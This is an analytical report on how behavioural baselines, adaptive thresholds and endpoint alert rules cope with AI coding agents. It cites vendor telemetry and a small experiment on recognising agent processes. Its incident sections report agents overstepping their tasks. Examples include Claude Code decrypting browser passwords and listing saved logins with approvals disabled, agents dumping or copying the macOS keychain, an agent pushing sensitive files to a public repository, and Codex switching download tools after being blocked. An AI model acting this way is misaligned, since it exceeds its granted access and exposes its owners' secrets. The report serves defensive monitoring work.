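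Some tests avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is the large number of innocent employees. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) drew ten random users from one CERT version and took only the insiders from another, so the second half of the test cannot measure false alarms on employees who never do anything wrong. *MambaITD* (2025) trained on 80 per cent of the daily sessions and added synthetic examples of the malicious ones. A detector trained this way learns to recognise CERT's scripted attackers, whereas a baseline is attractive because it should catch misuse nobody has seen before.

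False alerts per day are easier to interpret than F1. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) cut them from 79.72 to 6.32 a day on CERT version 4.2 by requiring several kinds of evidence to agree. At the same rate per employee, the 6.32 a day among 1,000 employees would become 632 a day among 100,000. The paper also wrongly describes CERT as data from a real enterprise, so it overstates what the test proves about other organisations.

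*Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017) reports that analysts would have had to review 250 cases a day, or 6.5 per cent of the data, to catch 90 per cent of the misuse.

Google's test is much more realistic. Fifteen employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for the next hardware product, while the rest of the company worked as usual. Google has over 100,000 full-time employees, and Facade's simplified logs hold about 10 billion events a year. If analysts investigated the ten highest-ranked people each day, they would find three or four of the 15 attackers.

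Kantchelian and colleagues emphasise the very low false positive rate, below 0.01 per cent of people a day. But at ten investigations a day for two weeks, only 2 or 3 per cent of the 140 investigations would be of an attacker, even with 15 attackers active in the company. The test also assumes that an analyst who investigates an attacker always recognises the attack. The volunteers were instructed to act outside their usual work, which is the behaviour Facade looks for, so real insiders who stay closer to their jobs would be harder to find.

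In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues insert fictional malicious activity into records of real users. This keeps the variety of ordinary behaviour, but the attacks are still invented.

### Ways to move a threshold

All these systems have to decide how quickly "normal" may change. The simplest moving threshold is a quantile over a sliding window. If q is the share of values that may trigger an alert, then

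```
threshold = the (1 − q) quantile of the last W values
```

With W = 30 days, the strictest possible threshold is the highest value of the past month. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that a window of N values can't support a target false-alarm rate below 1/N. A team would need about 274 years of one account's daily counts to reach Axelsson's rate of one false alarm in 100,000.

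An exponentially weighted average needs no stored window. It keeps a mean m and a variance v, and gives recent days more weight:

```
error:          e = x − m
alert if:       x > m + 3 × √v
then update:    m becomes m + λ × e
                v becomes (1 − λ) × (v + λ × e²)
```

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the mean adapts to new data. At λ = 0.2, a day's influence on the mean halves about every three days.

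Extreme-value fitting tries to estimate thresholds beyond anything in the record. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, trace the theory to the North Sea flood of 1953, after which Dutch engineers had to choose a dike height that waves would almost never exceed. The method sets a fairly high initial level t, collects the values above it, and fits a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed t. The threshold that a value should exceed with probability q is then about

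```
z = t + (σ / γ) × ((q × n / N)^(−γ) − 1)
```

Here n is the number of observations, N is the number that exceeded t, and σ and γ are the scale and shape of the fitted curve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 values exceed t = 40, with σ = 5 and γ = 0.1. The threshold is about 57 for q = 1 in 1,000 and about 97 for q = 1 in 100,000. If the true γ were 0, the second threshold would be about 78. Twenty values are too few to estimate γ precisely, so thresholds for very rare events should be treated with caution. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* checked such thresholds only at rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

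The fit also assumes that values are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. The basic version doesn't handle drifting data, so Siffer and colleagues wrote a separate one, DSPOT, that does. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) explains that DSPOT subtracts a sliding average of normal points before it fits the tail. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025), a study of overload attacks on mobile networks, recalculates the threshold at every time step and credits extreme-value theory with coping with drift, which seems too generous. Neither the basic version nor DSPOT is much use for an action like password decryption, because most accounts never perform it and a column of zeros has no tail to fit.

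A change-point test asks whether the whole level has shifted, and can tell the system to relearn its baseline. A common one, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up deviations from the old mean μ in units of the old standard deviation σ:

```
S becomes max(0, S + (x − μ) / σ − 0.5)
relearn if S > 5
```

Small random deviations cancel out, while a lasting shift accumulates. The limit of 5 is conventional, and *Data-Driven Threshold Machine* (2016) describes how to set such limits from a single series without assuming a particular distribution. *A Survey of Time Series Anomaly Detection Methods in the AIOps Domain* (2023) describes StepWise, a tool for relearning that looks for a lasting change and then adapts whatever anomaly detector the operator already runs.

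### Ten days with an agent

In this example, the account starts about 10 PowerShell processes a day, with counts of 9, 11, 10, 12 and 8 on days 1 to 5. On day 6, the employee switches on a coding agent, and the daily count rises to about 40. The frozen threshold stays at the old mean plus three standard deviations, or 16. The weighted threshold uses λ = 0.2. The window threshold is the highest count of the previous 30 days, which was 14 before day 6.

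| Day | Processes | Frozen | Weighted | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| 6 (agent on) | 40 | 16, alert | 15, alert | 14, alert |
| 7 | 42 | 16, alert | 52 | 40, alert |
| 8 | 38 | 16, alert | 66 | 42 |
| 9 | 41 | 16, alert | 70 | 42 |
| 10 | 39 | 16, alert | 73 | 42 |

The frozen threshold raises an alert for each developer every working day until somebody changes it. With 1,000 developers, that is 1,000 alerts a day with the same known cause.

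The weighted threshold raises only one alert, but it then rises too far. The jump on day 6 inflates the variance, so the threshold climbs to 73 although the account never exceeds 42. If an intruder added 25 processes on day 10, for a total of 64, the window threshold would catch them but the weighted threshold would not. If the agent's count stays near 40, a one-day burst of 25 extra processes would escape the weighted threshold on any day from 8 to 15. The weeks after a rollout are a bad time to miss an intrusion, since nobody yet knows what the new agent normally does.

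CUSUM signals the change on day 6. If the system then relearns for 14 days, it has no reliable threshold during that time unless it uses one based on colleagues who already use the agent.

Siffer and colleagues' algorithm leaves every flagged value out of its updates so that attacks don't raise the threshold. If its initial threshold were below 38, it would flag every day after the agent arrived and update on none of them, so it would behave like the frozen threshold. DSPOT has the same problem with so large a jump, because its sliding average also uses only the points it classifies as normal.

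### Learning slow misuse as normal

Now suppose there is no agent, and an intruder using the account increases its activity by 5 per cent a day. Ignoring random variation, the count passes the frozen threshold of 16 on day 10. The weighted threshold never raises an alert, even though the count quadruples in about a month, because the mean and variance rise with it. Leaving flagged values out of the baseline doesn't help, since the system never flags one, and it also stops the baseline from adjusting to a sudden legitimate change.

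CUSUM signals on day 8, two days before the frozen threshold. But if its signal triggers relearning without a human check, the system will adopt the intruder's activity as its new baseline. Someone has to find out why the level changed before the system accepts the new level. In an agent rollout, a single answer from the IT department can cover every developer who received the agent that week, so each laptop doesn't need a separate enquiry.

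To measure how much misuse a learned baseline can tolerate, Kantchelian and colleagues copied the events from the simulated attacks into Facade's training data and labelled them as normal. With up to four copies, analysts could still detect attack events by checking one event in 100,000. With up to 16 copies, they had to check one in 10,000. At 256 copies or more, Facade did worse than chance. The test was deliberately harsh, since the training data contained the same events Facade later had to find, but it suggests that occasional misuse in the history does limited harm and that constant repetition is dangerous. An agent that oversteps its task in the same way every day could create this repetition without any attacker.

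Facade also shows that some parts of a detector need updating less often than others. A model trained on data that ended a year before the exercise did about as well as a fresh one at the low alarm rates that matter, despite reorganisations and new projects. The model's learned associations between people and activity stayed fixed, while Google updated the facts about each person daily. A similar system for agents might keep the detection model fixed and update a list of which accounts run which agent, although nobody seems to have tested this.

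### When the agent uses its owner's account

The ten-day example assumed that the agent ran every day. In practice it may run on some days and not on others, and if it works under the employee's account, the baseline becomes a mixture of two behaviours. Let w be the share of days on which the agent runs, with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², while μ₀ and σ₀² describe the other days. The account's combined statistics are

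```
mean     = w × μ₁ + (1 − w) × μ₀
variance = w × σ₁² + (1 − w) × σ₀² + w × (1 − w) × (μ₁ − μ₀)²
```

Suppose an agent runs on half the days, and its account starts an average of 40 processes on those days and 10 on the others, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. A single baseline for the account would have a mean of 25, a count that almost never occurs. The gap between the two means accounts for most of the variance, so the standard deviation rises to about 15 and the three-standard-deviation threshold to about 70. An intruder could start 60 extra processes on a day without the agent without exceeding it. With separate baselines, the thresholds would be 46 for days with the agent and 16 for days without.

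Novelty tests are weakened more, because one permitted use is enough to disable them for that action, at least until the system discards old events. Once the agent has decrypted the browser's passwords, doing so is no longer new for the account, and the test won't raise an alert if a thief later does the same thing through it.

Separating the agent's behaviour from the user's requires knowing which processes belong to the agent, and behaviour alone may not reveal this. Even a rough label, such as whether an agent was running at that hour, would remove much of the extra variance, but it would not restore the novelty test for a thief who acts while the agent is running.

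### Contractors and agents with no history

A new account has no history, so every device, file and application is new to it. Products deal with this by holding back the affected rules until the baseline has matured. The resulting gap of about two weeks is a modest share of a new employee's time at the company, but most of a contractor's three-week job.

Exabeam concedes that baselines work less well for many agents, which may run for hours or days and then disappear. Their baselines never mature, so the rules that depend on them never fire. A contracted agent that gets a new identity for each task would always be in its learning period. Only rules that need no history would cover it, and these include the tripwire rules that agents have made less reliable.

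Data about peers can partly make up for a missing personal history. Facade needs no record of a particular person's past behaviour, because it describes people through their colleagues and updates that description daily. Google includes contractors and temporary workers, who have a usable profile early on if they have a manager and a calendar of meetings. An agent has no such colleagues. Kantchelian et al. say that Facade's description of a person doesn't apply to service accounts or AI agents, and that finding a suitable one for them is an open question. They say the same about commands typed ad hoc on a command line, which rules out Facade for the certutil example even when a human types the command.

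An agent could still have a peer group of other agents from the same supplier, doing similar work. A standard statistical remedy blends the group's average with the account's own:

```
baseline = (d × own mean + k × group mean) / (d + k)
```

Here d is the number of days of history and k sets the weight given to the group's average. With k = 14, a new agent starts on the group's average, and its own record has equal weight after two weeks. This works only if the group is well chosen. It also assumes that the group behaves properly, so if a supplier's agents all overreach, overreach will look normal.

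Facade has a filter that relies on a similar assumption. It discards a suspicious-looking event if enough similar people did something similar at about the same time, on the grounds that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. For requests to internal systems, the filter cut false alarms more than twentyfold at the strictest settings. For agents, it would remove many of the false alarms caused by a new add-on that reaches many laptops at once. But a hostile instruction on a popular web page could also reach many agents at once, and the filter might discard the evidence because so many agents had followed the instruction at about the same time.

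A monitor that uses a declared profile doesn't need a history of the agent's behaviour. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) gives its monitor a description of the agent's purpose, authorised workflows and limits of scope, and a language model judges whether a completed run stayed within them. The paper reports that on AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to injected instructions, this monitor detected drift from the agent's purpose better than monitors without the profile. A profile is easy to require in a contract, but a vague one will permit almost anything, and somebody has to keep it accurate.

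A buyer may not get access to a contracted agent's instructions. *TraceAegis* (2025) therefore builds its profiles from the agent's tool calls and their inputs, outputs and order, which an organisation can record at a network gateway. This misses any calls that bypass the gateway, and it again needs past runs to learn from.

### Are agents more predictable than people?

The obvious solution to the mixture problem is to give each agent its own account and baseline. Exabeam recommends treating long-running agents as users, and claims that its existing detection rules then apply unchanged. According to its white paper, however, one agent may use an access key for a code repository, a service account for a database and a separate email address, so the logs show three unrelated identities. The company says that linking them is still a research problem.

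A separate baseline is useful only if the agent behaves regularly enough to have one. Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) assert in *Fortifying the Agentic Web* that programmed objectives make agents "more predictable in some respects" than people, but they offer no measurement. Hunt, chief product officer of Securonix, which sells baselines for agents, writes in *AEBA* that an agent's activity settles into a pattern over time. His example is a hypothetical agent that summarises documents for one team. Exabeam sells a competing product and recommends much the same purchase, but it claims that two runs of the same workflow may produce completely different sequences of actions.

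In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model did each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

He measured how consistent pairs of runs were in the order of tools used and in the arguments, the details passed to each tool. To compare the order, he counted the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, relative to the length of the longer sequence. The average similarity was 0.87, where 1 means identical. To compare the arguments, he divided the number of matching details by the number of distinct details in the two runs. The average was only 0.69, and it fell to 0.52 when the request was ambiguous.

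In this test, five of the six models averaged between 1.6 and 2.2 distinct tool sequences in ten runs, and Llama 3.3 averaged 3.3, so Exabeam's "completely different" sequences were not typical. But the test repeated identical tasks, and a working agent gets different requests all day, which should make its activity more varied. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

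Yagubyan did not test people, so the study can't show whether agents are more predictable than people. An agent with one narrow job may well be more regular than an employee, while a general coding agent may be as varied in its behaviour as a whole department. A fair test would give agents and people the same mixture of work and compare them on the features a security product records.

Irregular behaviour is also weak evidence of misuse, because it may mean only that the agent is failing at its task. In Yagubyan's study, combinations of model and task with more consistent tool sequences were correct in 90.2 per cent of runs, compared with 61.2 per cent for the others. A baseline detector would therefore send ordinary task failures to the security team.

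The difference between tools and arguments matters most for agents that work through a command shell. Such an agent may use one tool for nearly everything, so the order of its tools reveals little. The `certutil -encode` command, the file name and the destination address are all arguments. In Yagubyan's test, the arguments were also where agents varied most.

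## What endpoint and alert records show since agents arrived

The agents in Yagubyan's test worked with simulated tools, but in the summer of 2026 several security companies published figures on the alerts that agents set off on customers' computers. One company counted machines, another counted alerts and another counted investigated cases, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between their figures.

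### A week of Windows telemetry

Sophos examined seven days of rule hits in June 2026 from the behavioural engine in its Windows endpoint software. The engine has blocking rules, which stop an action, and silent rules, which only record it. For both kinds, Sophos selected the hits in processes that an AI agent had started, directly or through other programs. It counted the different machines with hits, so an agent that retried a command fifty times did not inflate the totals.

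Among the blocking rules, credential access (getting at stored logins) made up 56.2 per cent of hits and execution 28.8 per cent. Among the silent rules, evasion made up 38.5 per cent, command and control 34.0 and execution 11.1. Sophos explains that agents make network calls, start child processes and write command lines that resemble those of attackers.

The first set of figures includes only what Sophos had already decided to block, so it doesn't show that agents spend most of their time on actions involving passwords. The silent rules probably give a better idea of what agents usually do, although they too cover only behaviour that somebody thought worth writing a rule for.

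Sophos publishes no machine counts, but its percentages suggest a small sample. The shares for credential access, execution and the third-largest category, at 4.1 per cent, match 41, 21 and 3 out of 73. Four rules divide the credential hits at 42.6, 36.2, 12.8 and 8.5 per cent, which match 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. The 47 hits can come from 41 machines because one machine can trigger two rules. Larger totals could produce the same percentages, but totals this small would rarely fit so well by chance. Sophos has more than 625,000 customer organisations, according to its *AI Security 2026* (2026), but if this inference is right, the 56.2 per cent for credential access comes from about 40 machines, and one popular add-on could change it considerably.

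The 4.1 per cent category covers Adaptive Attack Protection, which blocked programs with a low reputation in Sophos' global data. None of the programs appeared malicious. A program that an agent has just compiled has no reputation, so developers' machines will probably keep producing such hits.

### Which rules Sophos would change

The largest of the credential rules targets browser-password theft by detecting use of the Data Protection API, a Windows encryption service. It fires on the browser add-on described earlier, which belongs to GStack, a widely used pack of skills for coding agents. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly benign but would keep the rule firing, because the rule was written to block the decryption of browser credentials from PowerShell.

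In another credential case that looked worse, Claude Code shut down the browser's processes and ran a Python script named `decrypt_wp_pass.py`, which read the browser's credential stores. It also ran `cmdkey /list`, which lists the logins saved in Windows Credential Manager. The user had started Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which lets it act without asking for approval. Sophos says the Credential Manager command alone would be enough to get an analyst on a call, and that Sophos would keep flagging such commands regardless of who runs them.

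The old rule against string formatting in PowerShell is the only one in these examples that Sophos reports changing. It was easier to relax than the password rule because it detects a style of writing code, which does no damage in itself. Sophos doesn't report how many true detections it lost by changing the rule.

Codex's attempts to download the Python installer are harder to classify. They lasted about ten minutes, and the final switch from certutil to bitsadmin took only seconds. Sophos points out that changing tools after a block used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely. It doesn't judge the two rules involved specifically, but it lists cycling through download tools among the actions that defenders flag for good reason, which implies that the rules should stay.

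The Hacker News' report on the study instead treats retried downloads as noise that a team can usually filter out. It suggests limiting the rule by the agent's parent process, its working folder or the reputation of the download site. It credits Sophos with this advice, but Sophos wrote only that some rules will need tuning for known agents. Allowing downloads from python.org would have removed this false alert without exempting anything else Codex does, whereas an exclusion based on the parent process would also cover a Codex session that an attacker had hijacked.

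In the last example, Cursor used PowerShell to write a script into the Windows startup folder, where it would run at every login. Sophos calls this a red flag for any program other than a trusted installer, and would keep the rule firing. The file's name suggests a link to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos couldn't confirm the script's purpose without its contents, so the activity hasn't been shown to be harmless.

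### 73,000 alerts from security operations centres

In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts for Intezer, which sells software that triages alerts automatically. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43 per cent, were related to AI. Their number rose every month, so the share was probably above this average by the end of the study.

The reported rise from February to June 2026 is 685 per cent, or nearly eightfold. Fishbein applies this figure once to AI-related alerts as a share of all alerts and once to their number. Both can be right only if the total number of alerts stayed about the same. Intezer was adding customers during the study, and new customers bring new alerts even if nobody uses agents more than before, so a rise in the share would be much better evidence of a real change.

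Fishbein also mentions an 18-fold rise in six months, without saying which six, and says that volume is "doubling and tripling month over month". An eightfold rise over four months averages 67 per cent a month, which is slower than doubling but still very fast. A team that planned for February's workload would have been badly short of time by June.

Fishbein sorted the AI-related alerts by cause. Noise, meaning legitimate activity that triggered a detection, made up 94.1 per cent. Another 5.8 per cent (about 4,200) were security risks, and 0.02 per cent (about 15) were real attacks.

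The real attacks were phishing emails that used AI brands as bait, such as a fake invitation to an "OpenAI Partner Summit". None of the attacks was carried out by an organisation's own agent. A company with no agents could have received the same emails, so these 15 alerts are almost no evidence of how well behavioural rules catch agents.

There were no confirmed compromises from the agents' own actions in 73,000 alerts. When an event never occurs in a sample, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is approximately 3 divided by the sample size, which here is about 1 in 24,000, assuming that the alerts were independent and that Fishbein labelled them all correctly. If a miss is 500 times as costly as a false alert, the cost rule described earlier requires at least 1 alert in 501 to be true. Investigating every AI-related alert just to find a compromised agent would fall far short of that,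 although an individual detection rule might meet it.

Counting the security risks as true alerts raises precision from 0.02 to 5.8 per cent on the same data. In one case, an AI code editor opened a tunnel that exposed a service on the laptop to the internet. In another, an agent that needed a single access token copied the entire macOS keychain, with every stored secret, into a temporary file. No attacker was involved, but many employers would call the keychain copy misuse.

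It is also unclear which alerts indicate risk and which are noise. Most of the risk comes from agents running with approval prompts switched off, and Fishbein says these sessions are also the largest source of false positives. The noisiest detections were benign 77 to 99 per cent of the time. One exception was a rule for ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades someone to paste in a malicious command. Only 37 per cent of its alerts were benign, largely because it fires on coding agents started with `--yolo`, another option that skips approvals. A company that allows this option might count many of the remaining alerts as false positives.

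### What the triage software did with them

Routine actions caused some of the false alerts. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude Desktop triggered a rule named "Ransomware Operations detected" at several customers. In another case, Codex looked for a free network port on a laptop and started a Python script there, which triggered an alert for a possible reverse shell, a connection that lets an intruder control a machine remotely.

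One detection rule at one customer produced 55 per cent of all the "critical" verdicts. It flagged the activity as attack tools being moved between machines, but a developer's coding agent was setting up a command-line environment. With alerts this concentrated, the totals could change noticeably if one customer fixed one rule, and Fishbein's percentages may be a poor guide to any particular company.

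Intezer's software had already processed the same alerts without human help. It classified 79.8 per cent of them as benign, closed 81.7 per cent and escalated 5.4 per cent, or about 3,900, to an analyst. It flagged the rest for follow-up.

The software closed more alerts than were called benign, so it must have closed at least 1.9 per cent, or about 1,400 alerts, without a benign verdict. It also escalated slightly fewer alerts than Fishbein classed as risks. Even if every escalation had concerned a real risk, about 300 risks or attacks would not have gone straight to an analyst, though some may have been in the follow-up group.

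### From alerts to investigated cases

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* covers a later stage by reviewing cases from the company's managed detection and response service, whose analysts investigate threats for customers. Between 2 July 2025 and 29 June 2026, 86 cases had a tag for AI involvement. The reviewers confirmed 34 as adversarial. Another 25 were benign developer tools that had triggered behavioural detections, and the remaining 27 only contained an AI keyword.

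Two in five of these cases were therefore real attacks, compared with one in 5,000 of Fishbein's alerts. Most of this difference is probably because the companies counted at different stages. An alert normally becomes a case only after a person or software decides it deserves a closer look, and by then most false alarms have been removed.

The 34 confirmed cases also provide little evidence about the precision of rules that monitor agents. In nearly all of them, attackers offered fake AI websites or software, so that an employee looking for Claude installed malware instead. Sophos found no confirmed case of an agent driving an intrusion with minimal human involvement. The records contain hardly any true alarms of the same kind to compare with the 25 false alarms from developer tools.

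The records don't always show whether an agent took part. In two cases, Sophos confirmed that a machine had run a malicious software package but couldn't establish whether a person or an agent had installed it. One package was a poisoned copy of LiteLLM, and the other was a plugin called claude-mem.

Analysts' investigations found four more AI-related attacks, bringing the total to 38. The tagging had therefore missed at least four of the 38, or about one in ten. These records contain few other indications of how many attacks go uncounted.

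### CrowdStrike's figure of 2.5

CrowdStrike, another endpoint security company, has published a much higher figure. According to its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), detection leads triggered by agents are "tracking at 2.5x the rate of human-triggered leads". A lead is activity that the company's systems pick out for its threat hunters. If "rate" here refers to the number of leads, agents trigger about 71 per cent of the leads from the two groups combined.

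CrowdStrike has worded the claim in several ways. *AIDR* (2026), a product announcement, limits it to monitored endpoints. In a summary of the threat report, CrowdStrike (2026) writes that agents produce 2.5 times "more" leads than manual activity. But in a press release, CrowdStrike (2026) says that agent-triggered leads *grew* at 2.5 times the rate of human-triggered ones. If human-triggered leads had risen by 10 per cent and agent-triggered leads by 25 per cent, the growth claim would be true even if agents caused only one lead in a thousand.

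Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026) dates the figure to the first quarter of 2026 and concludes that agents have overtaken people as the leading source of risky behaviour on corporate endpoints. The press release does not support that conclusion. It is also unclear from these passages whether the rate is per machine, per agent or per hour.

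Leads are also much weaker evidence than alerts. CrowdStrike handles more than 14 million leads a day but sends customers only about 36,000 notifications and alerts a year, or one for every 140,000 leads. Agents could produce most of the leads and still account for a tiny share of the alerts customers receive, so even the larger reading is compatible with Fishbein's 0.43 per cent.

Some agent-triggered leads concern real problems. CrowdStrike's hunters saw an agent try to complete a data-sharing task by putting sensitive company files in a public repository. But one example can't show how common such leads are.

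### A laptop that fits two explanations

Large alert counts don't show how hard it can be to label a single alert. Elastic, which makes security software, reconstructed several days of activity on one developer's Mac in July 2026.

On 20 July, the software flagged programs used for private networks and tunnels. A tunnel service gives a program on a laptop a public web address without changing the firewall. On 22 July, a rule that records every process started by an AI tool began recording far more activity. The next day, a script running under Claude Code repeatedly tried a login page at a tunnel address until the page responded, then sent a username and password and downloaded a summary of spending. The session also opened a second tunnel through Cloudflare and installed LaunchAgents, background jobs that macOS starts automatically. One regularly checked that the public address still worked.

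Malware that reports to a controller can behave in much the same way, and so can an agent that a developer has asked to put a small dashboard online and keep running. Elastic doesn't choose between the two explanations. It says the reputation of the web addresses can't distinguish them, since both developers and criminals use free tunnel services. A case like this doesn't fit any of Fishbein's three categories.

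Several of Elastic's rules had fired, including one for AI tools that set themselves to start automatically, but no single rule covered the whole sequence. Elastic advises keeping alerts for tunnels, automatic startup and passwords sent over the network at high severity, even when a trusted agent is the parent process. It would use the much more frequent records of ordinary child processes only as background. This advice is close to Sophos' view and seems sensible, because a laptop is just as exposed when the program responsible has a valid signature.

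Claude Code normally reads its own login token from the macOS keychain, and Elastic treats that as expected behaviour. But on another machine, a Cursor session tried to dump the decrypted keychain and search it for tokens to other services, and the security software blocked the attempt. Fishbein's data contain a similar dump. A rule that excluded reads of the agent's own token but still fired on a full dump would avoid a routine false alarm without exempting the agent entirely.

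Harmless agent activity and a real attack can also happen on the same machine at the same time. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes a Linux intrusion in which the user tried to use Codex to remove the intruder. The attempts failed at first, and analysts had to separate the user's commands from the attacker's. A team that dismissed every alert from that machine because Codex was running would also have dismissed the alerts caused by the attacker.

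### No count of the agents

A security team needs to know how many machines ran an agent, including those that never set off a rule, to work out a benign firing rate. Neither Sophos nor Fishbein gives that number. Techzine reports that CrowdStrike's software detects more than 1,800 AI applications, with nearly 160 million installations. But those applications may not all be agents, and the figure isn't matched to a count of alerts.

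The missing number, how many machines had GStack's browser add-on, could change the conclusion. Suppose that 20 machines each triggered Sophos' browser-password rule on one day that week, as the percentages suggest. If 1,000 machines had the add-on, the rule fired on one machine-day in 350. If 100,000 had it, the rule fired on one in 35,000. The first rate would give a large company too many false alerts, as in the invented fleet, while the second might be tolerable.

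Fishbein's eightfold rise in alerts doesn't show whether agents are behaving differently. It could come from eight times as many agents, or from five times as many if each set off about 60 per cent more alerts.

### Misuse that set off no alert

All of these records begin with a rule, a lead or a case, so they leave out any misuse that none of these picked up. If an agent sent a customer list to an approved online service using only commands that no rule covers, the incident would not be counted among Fishbein's 15 attacks or Sophos' 34 confirmed cases. The records therefore give some information about precision but almost none about recall.

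Attackers' use of AI is also hard to see. Sophos says that AI assistance leaves no visible trace in the telemetry of many incidents and is probably more common than any vendor can prove. Investigators knew about the intruder's dozen agents only because the intruder had left the development files on a machine Sophos could examine.

The companies also chose the labels, and the results help to promote their products. A high share of noise strengthens the case for Intezer's automatic triage, and a surge in agent-triggered leads does the same for CrowdStrike's new agent monitoring. The figures may still be accurate, and Sophos in particular is careful to call its week of data a first pass. But each company sees only its own customers, whose use of agents may be unusual.

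An independent check would have to include agent sessions that set off no rule. Reviewers could take a random sample of these and see whether each agent followed its instructions and stayed within the limits its owner had set. Neither Sophos nor Fishbein reports having done this.

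## Experiments on recognising agents and on decoy files

A security team has to know which processes belong to agents before it can sample agent sessions or put agents' alerts in a separate queue. Canale and Soulis tested how well software can identify these processes on a Windows laptop. Their experiment is small, but it shows where each kind of evidence fails.

### Evidence that an agent is at work

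The most familiar evidence is a program's chain of parent processes, which helps only if the security software recognises the agent and the chain is intact. While Canale and Soulis were building their test, an AI coding agent ran the experiments for them. In an early run, their detector correctly attributed one of the test programs to that agent, its ancestor. They then started every test program through a launcher that exited immediately, so the programs had no living ancestor. A detector that looks only at running processes can't trace such a program, but one that has recorded every process start may be able to.

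The remote service a program connects to is often better evidence. A program that connects to Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers is probably using a language model, and Canale and Soulis compiled a catalogue of 184 host names and address ranges to check connections against. But a chat program makes the same connections without running any commands. Some agents reach their model through a reseller or a relay with an unrelated name, and an agent that uses a model on the same laptop needs no outside connection.

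Configuration files show that somebody has set up an agent, even if it isn't running. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all keep settings in known places in the user's home folder. These files don't show whether the agent issued a particular command, and other software can start using the same locations. An earlier version of the catalogue treated one folder as a trace of GitHub's command-line agent, but the code editor VS Code had begun to use the same folder, so the detector reported a tool that wasn't installed.

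Giving an agent its own account puts its identity in the user field of every log record. A workload identity, a credential issued to a program instead of a person, does the same when the agent signs in to other services. Both work only if somebody sets them up and the agent uses them. A script that an employee wrote without telling anyone will run under the employee's name. Canale and Soulis point out that proposals for agent identifiers and activity logs in general assume that agents cooperate.

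The agent platform's logs can be the most informative source, because they may include the user's instructions and each tool call. On a laptop, though, they are usually stored among the user's files, where an agent with the user's privileges could alter them. They may also contain private conversations. Canale and Soulis chose not to read any content and used only the time an agent's history folder last changed, which shows that someone used the agent but not what it did.

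Agents differ greatly in how much evidence they leave. On the test laptop, Claude Code left a recognisable program path, a connection to its provider, a series of shells, an installation record, configuration folders and a usage history. A short home-made Python agent left only the connection and the shell. Without a list of model services to check the connection against, the agent looked like any other script.

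### The behavioural twin

Canale and Soulis argue that a detector can't reliably recognise that script from its behaviour alone. They define identity as anything that names a program or service, such as a file path, a publisher or a host name. Behaviour is everything else, including the shape of the process tree and the number and timing of connections.

An agent might contact a model every few seconds and pass commands to a shell. Changing only the address, so that the program contacts the public index of Python packages instead, turns it into an ordinary automation script with the same behaviour. Canale and Soulis call this script the agent's behavioural twin. A detector that uses only behaviour must give both programs the same verdict, so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the twin.

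They admit that the logic is trivial, but it matters because ordinary development tools are nearly twins. For example, `npm install`, which developers use to add JavaScript packages, downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs installation scripts through a shell. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in intrusion detection, where methods that ignore which program is acting struggle to separate administrators' work from attacks.

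The argument applies fully only to exact twins. A real agent receives its model's answer as a stream of small pieces and often runs a command soon after the answer ends. A more detailed behavioural detector might use that timing. Canale and Soulis cite a study that identified, with an F1 score of 0.866, which agent had produced a network recording. Such methods need equipment on the network path and don't reveal which process or user was responsible.

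Canale and Soulis' detector combines the two kinds of evidence. Its main rule looks for a process that is connected to a known model service and has a shell or interpreter among its children or grandchildren. The connection distinguishes the agent from its twin, and the shell distinguishes it from a chat program.

### Twelve synthetic agents on one workstation

To test this, they wrote 12 synthetic agents in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Every five seconds, most of the agents contacted a real model service and sent a harmless command to a shell. The agents used invalid access keys, so the services refused the requests and no model responded. One agent used a simulated local model, one drove a browser, and one ran on a copy of Node.js renamed `updater.exe`.

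Three of the nine harmless workloads were behavioural twins, which ran the agents' own scripts against other services. Five were ordinary development tasks, such as `npm install` and copying a code repository. The ninth was a loop of commands that had inherited a setting containing the address of an AI gateway, as can happen on a developer's machine.

Canale and Soulis ran everything five times on one workstation and watched each program for 24 seconds. They compared their detector with a list of known program names and with two behavioural rules. The first rule fires when an interpreter, such as Python or Node.js, has an outbound connection on port 443 (the usual port for encrypted web traffic) and a shell among its child or grandchild processes. The second applies the same test to any program. The table counts a program as flagged if the detector flagged it in most runs.

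| Detector | Agents caught (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Interpreter with connection and shell | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Any program with connection and shell | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Canale and Soulis' detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, along with `npm install`. They missed the agent with the local model because it had no outbound connection on that port, and the agent that drove a browser because it had no shell. The first rule also missed the renamed copy of Node.js. Among the programs already running on the workstation, the second rule correctly flagged Claude Code but also flagged VS Code and the Windows desktop program.

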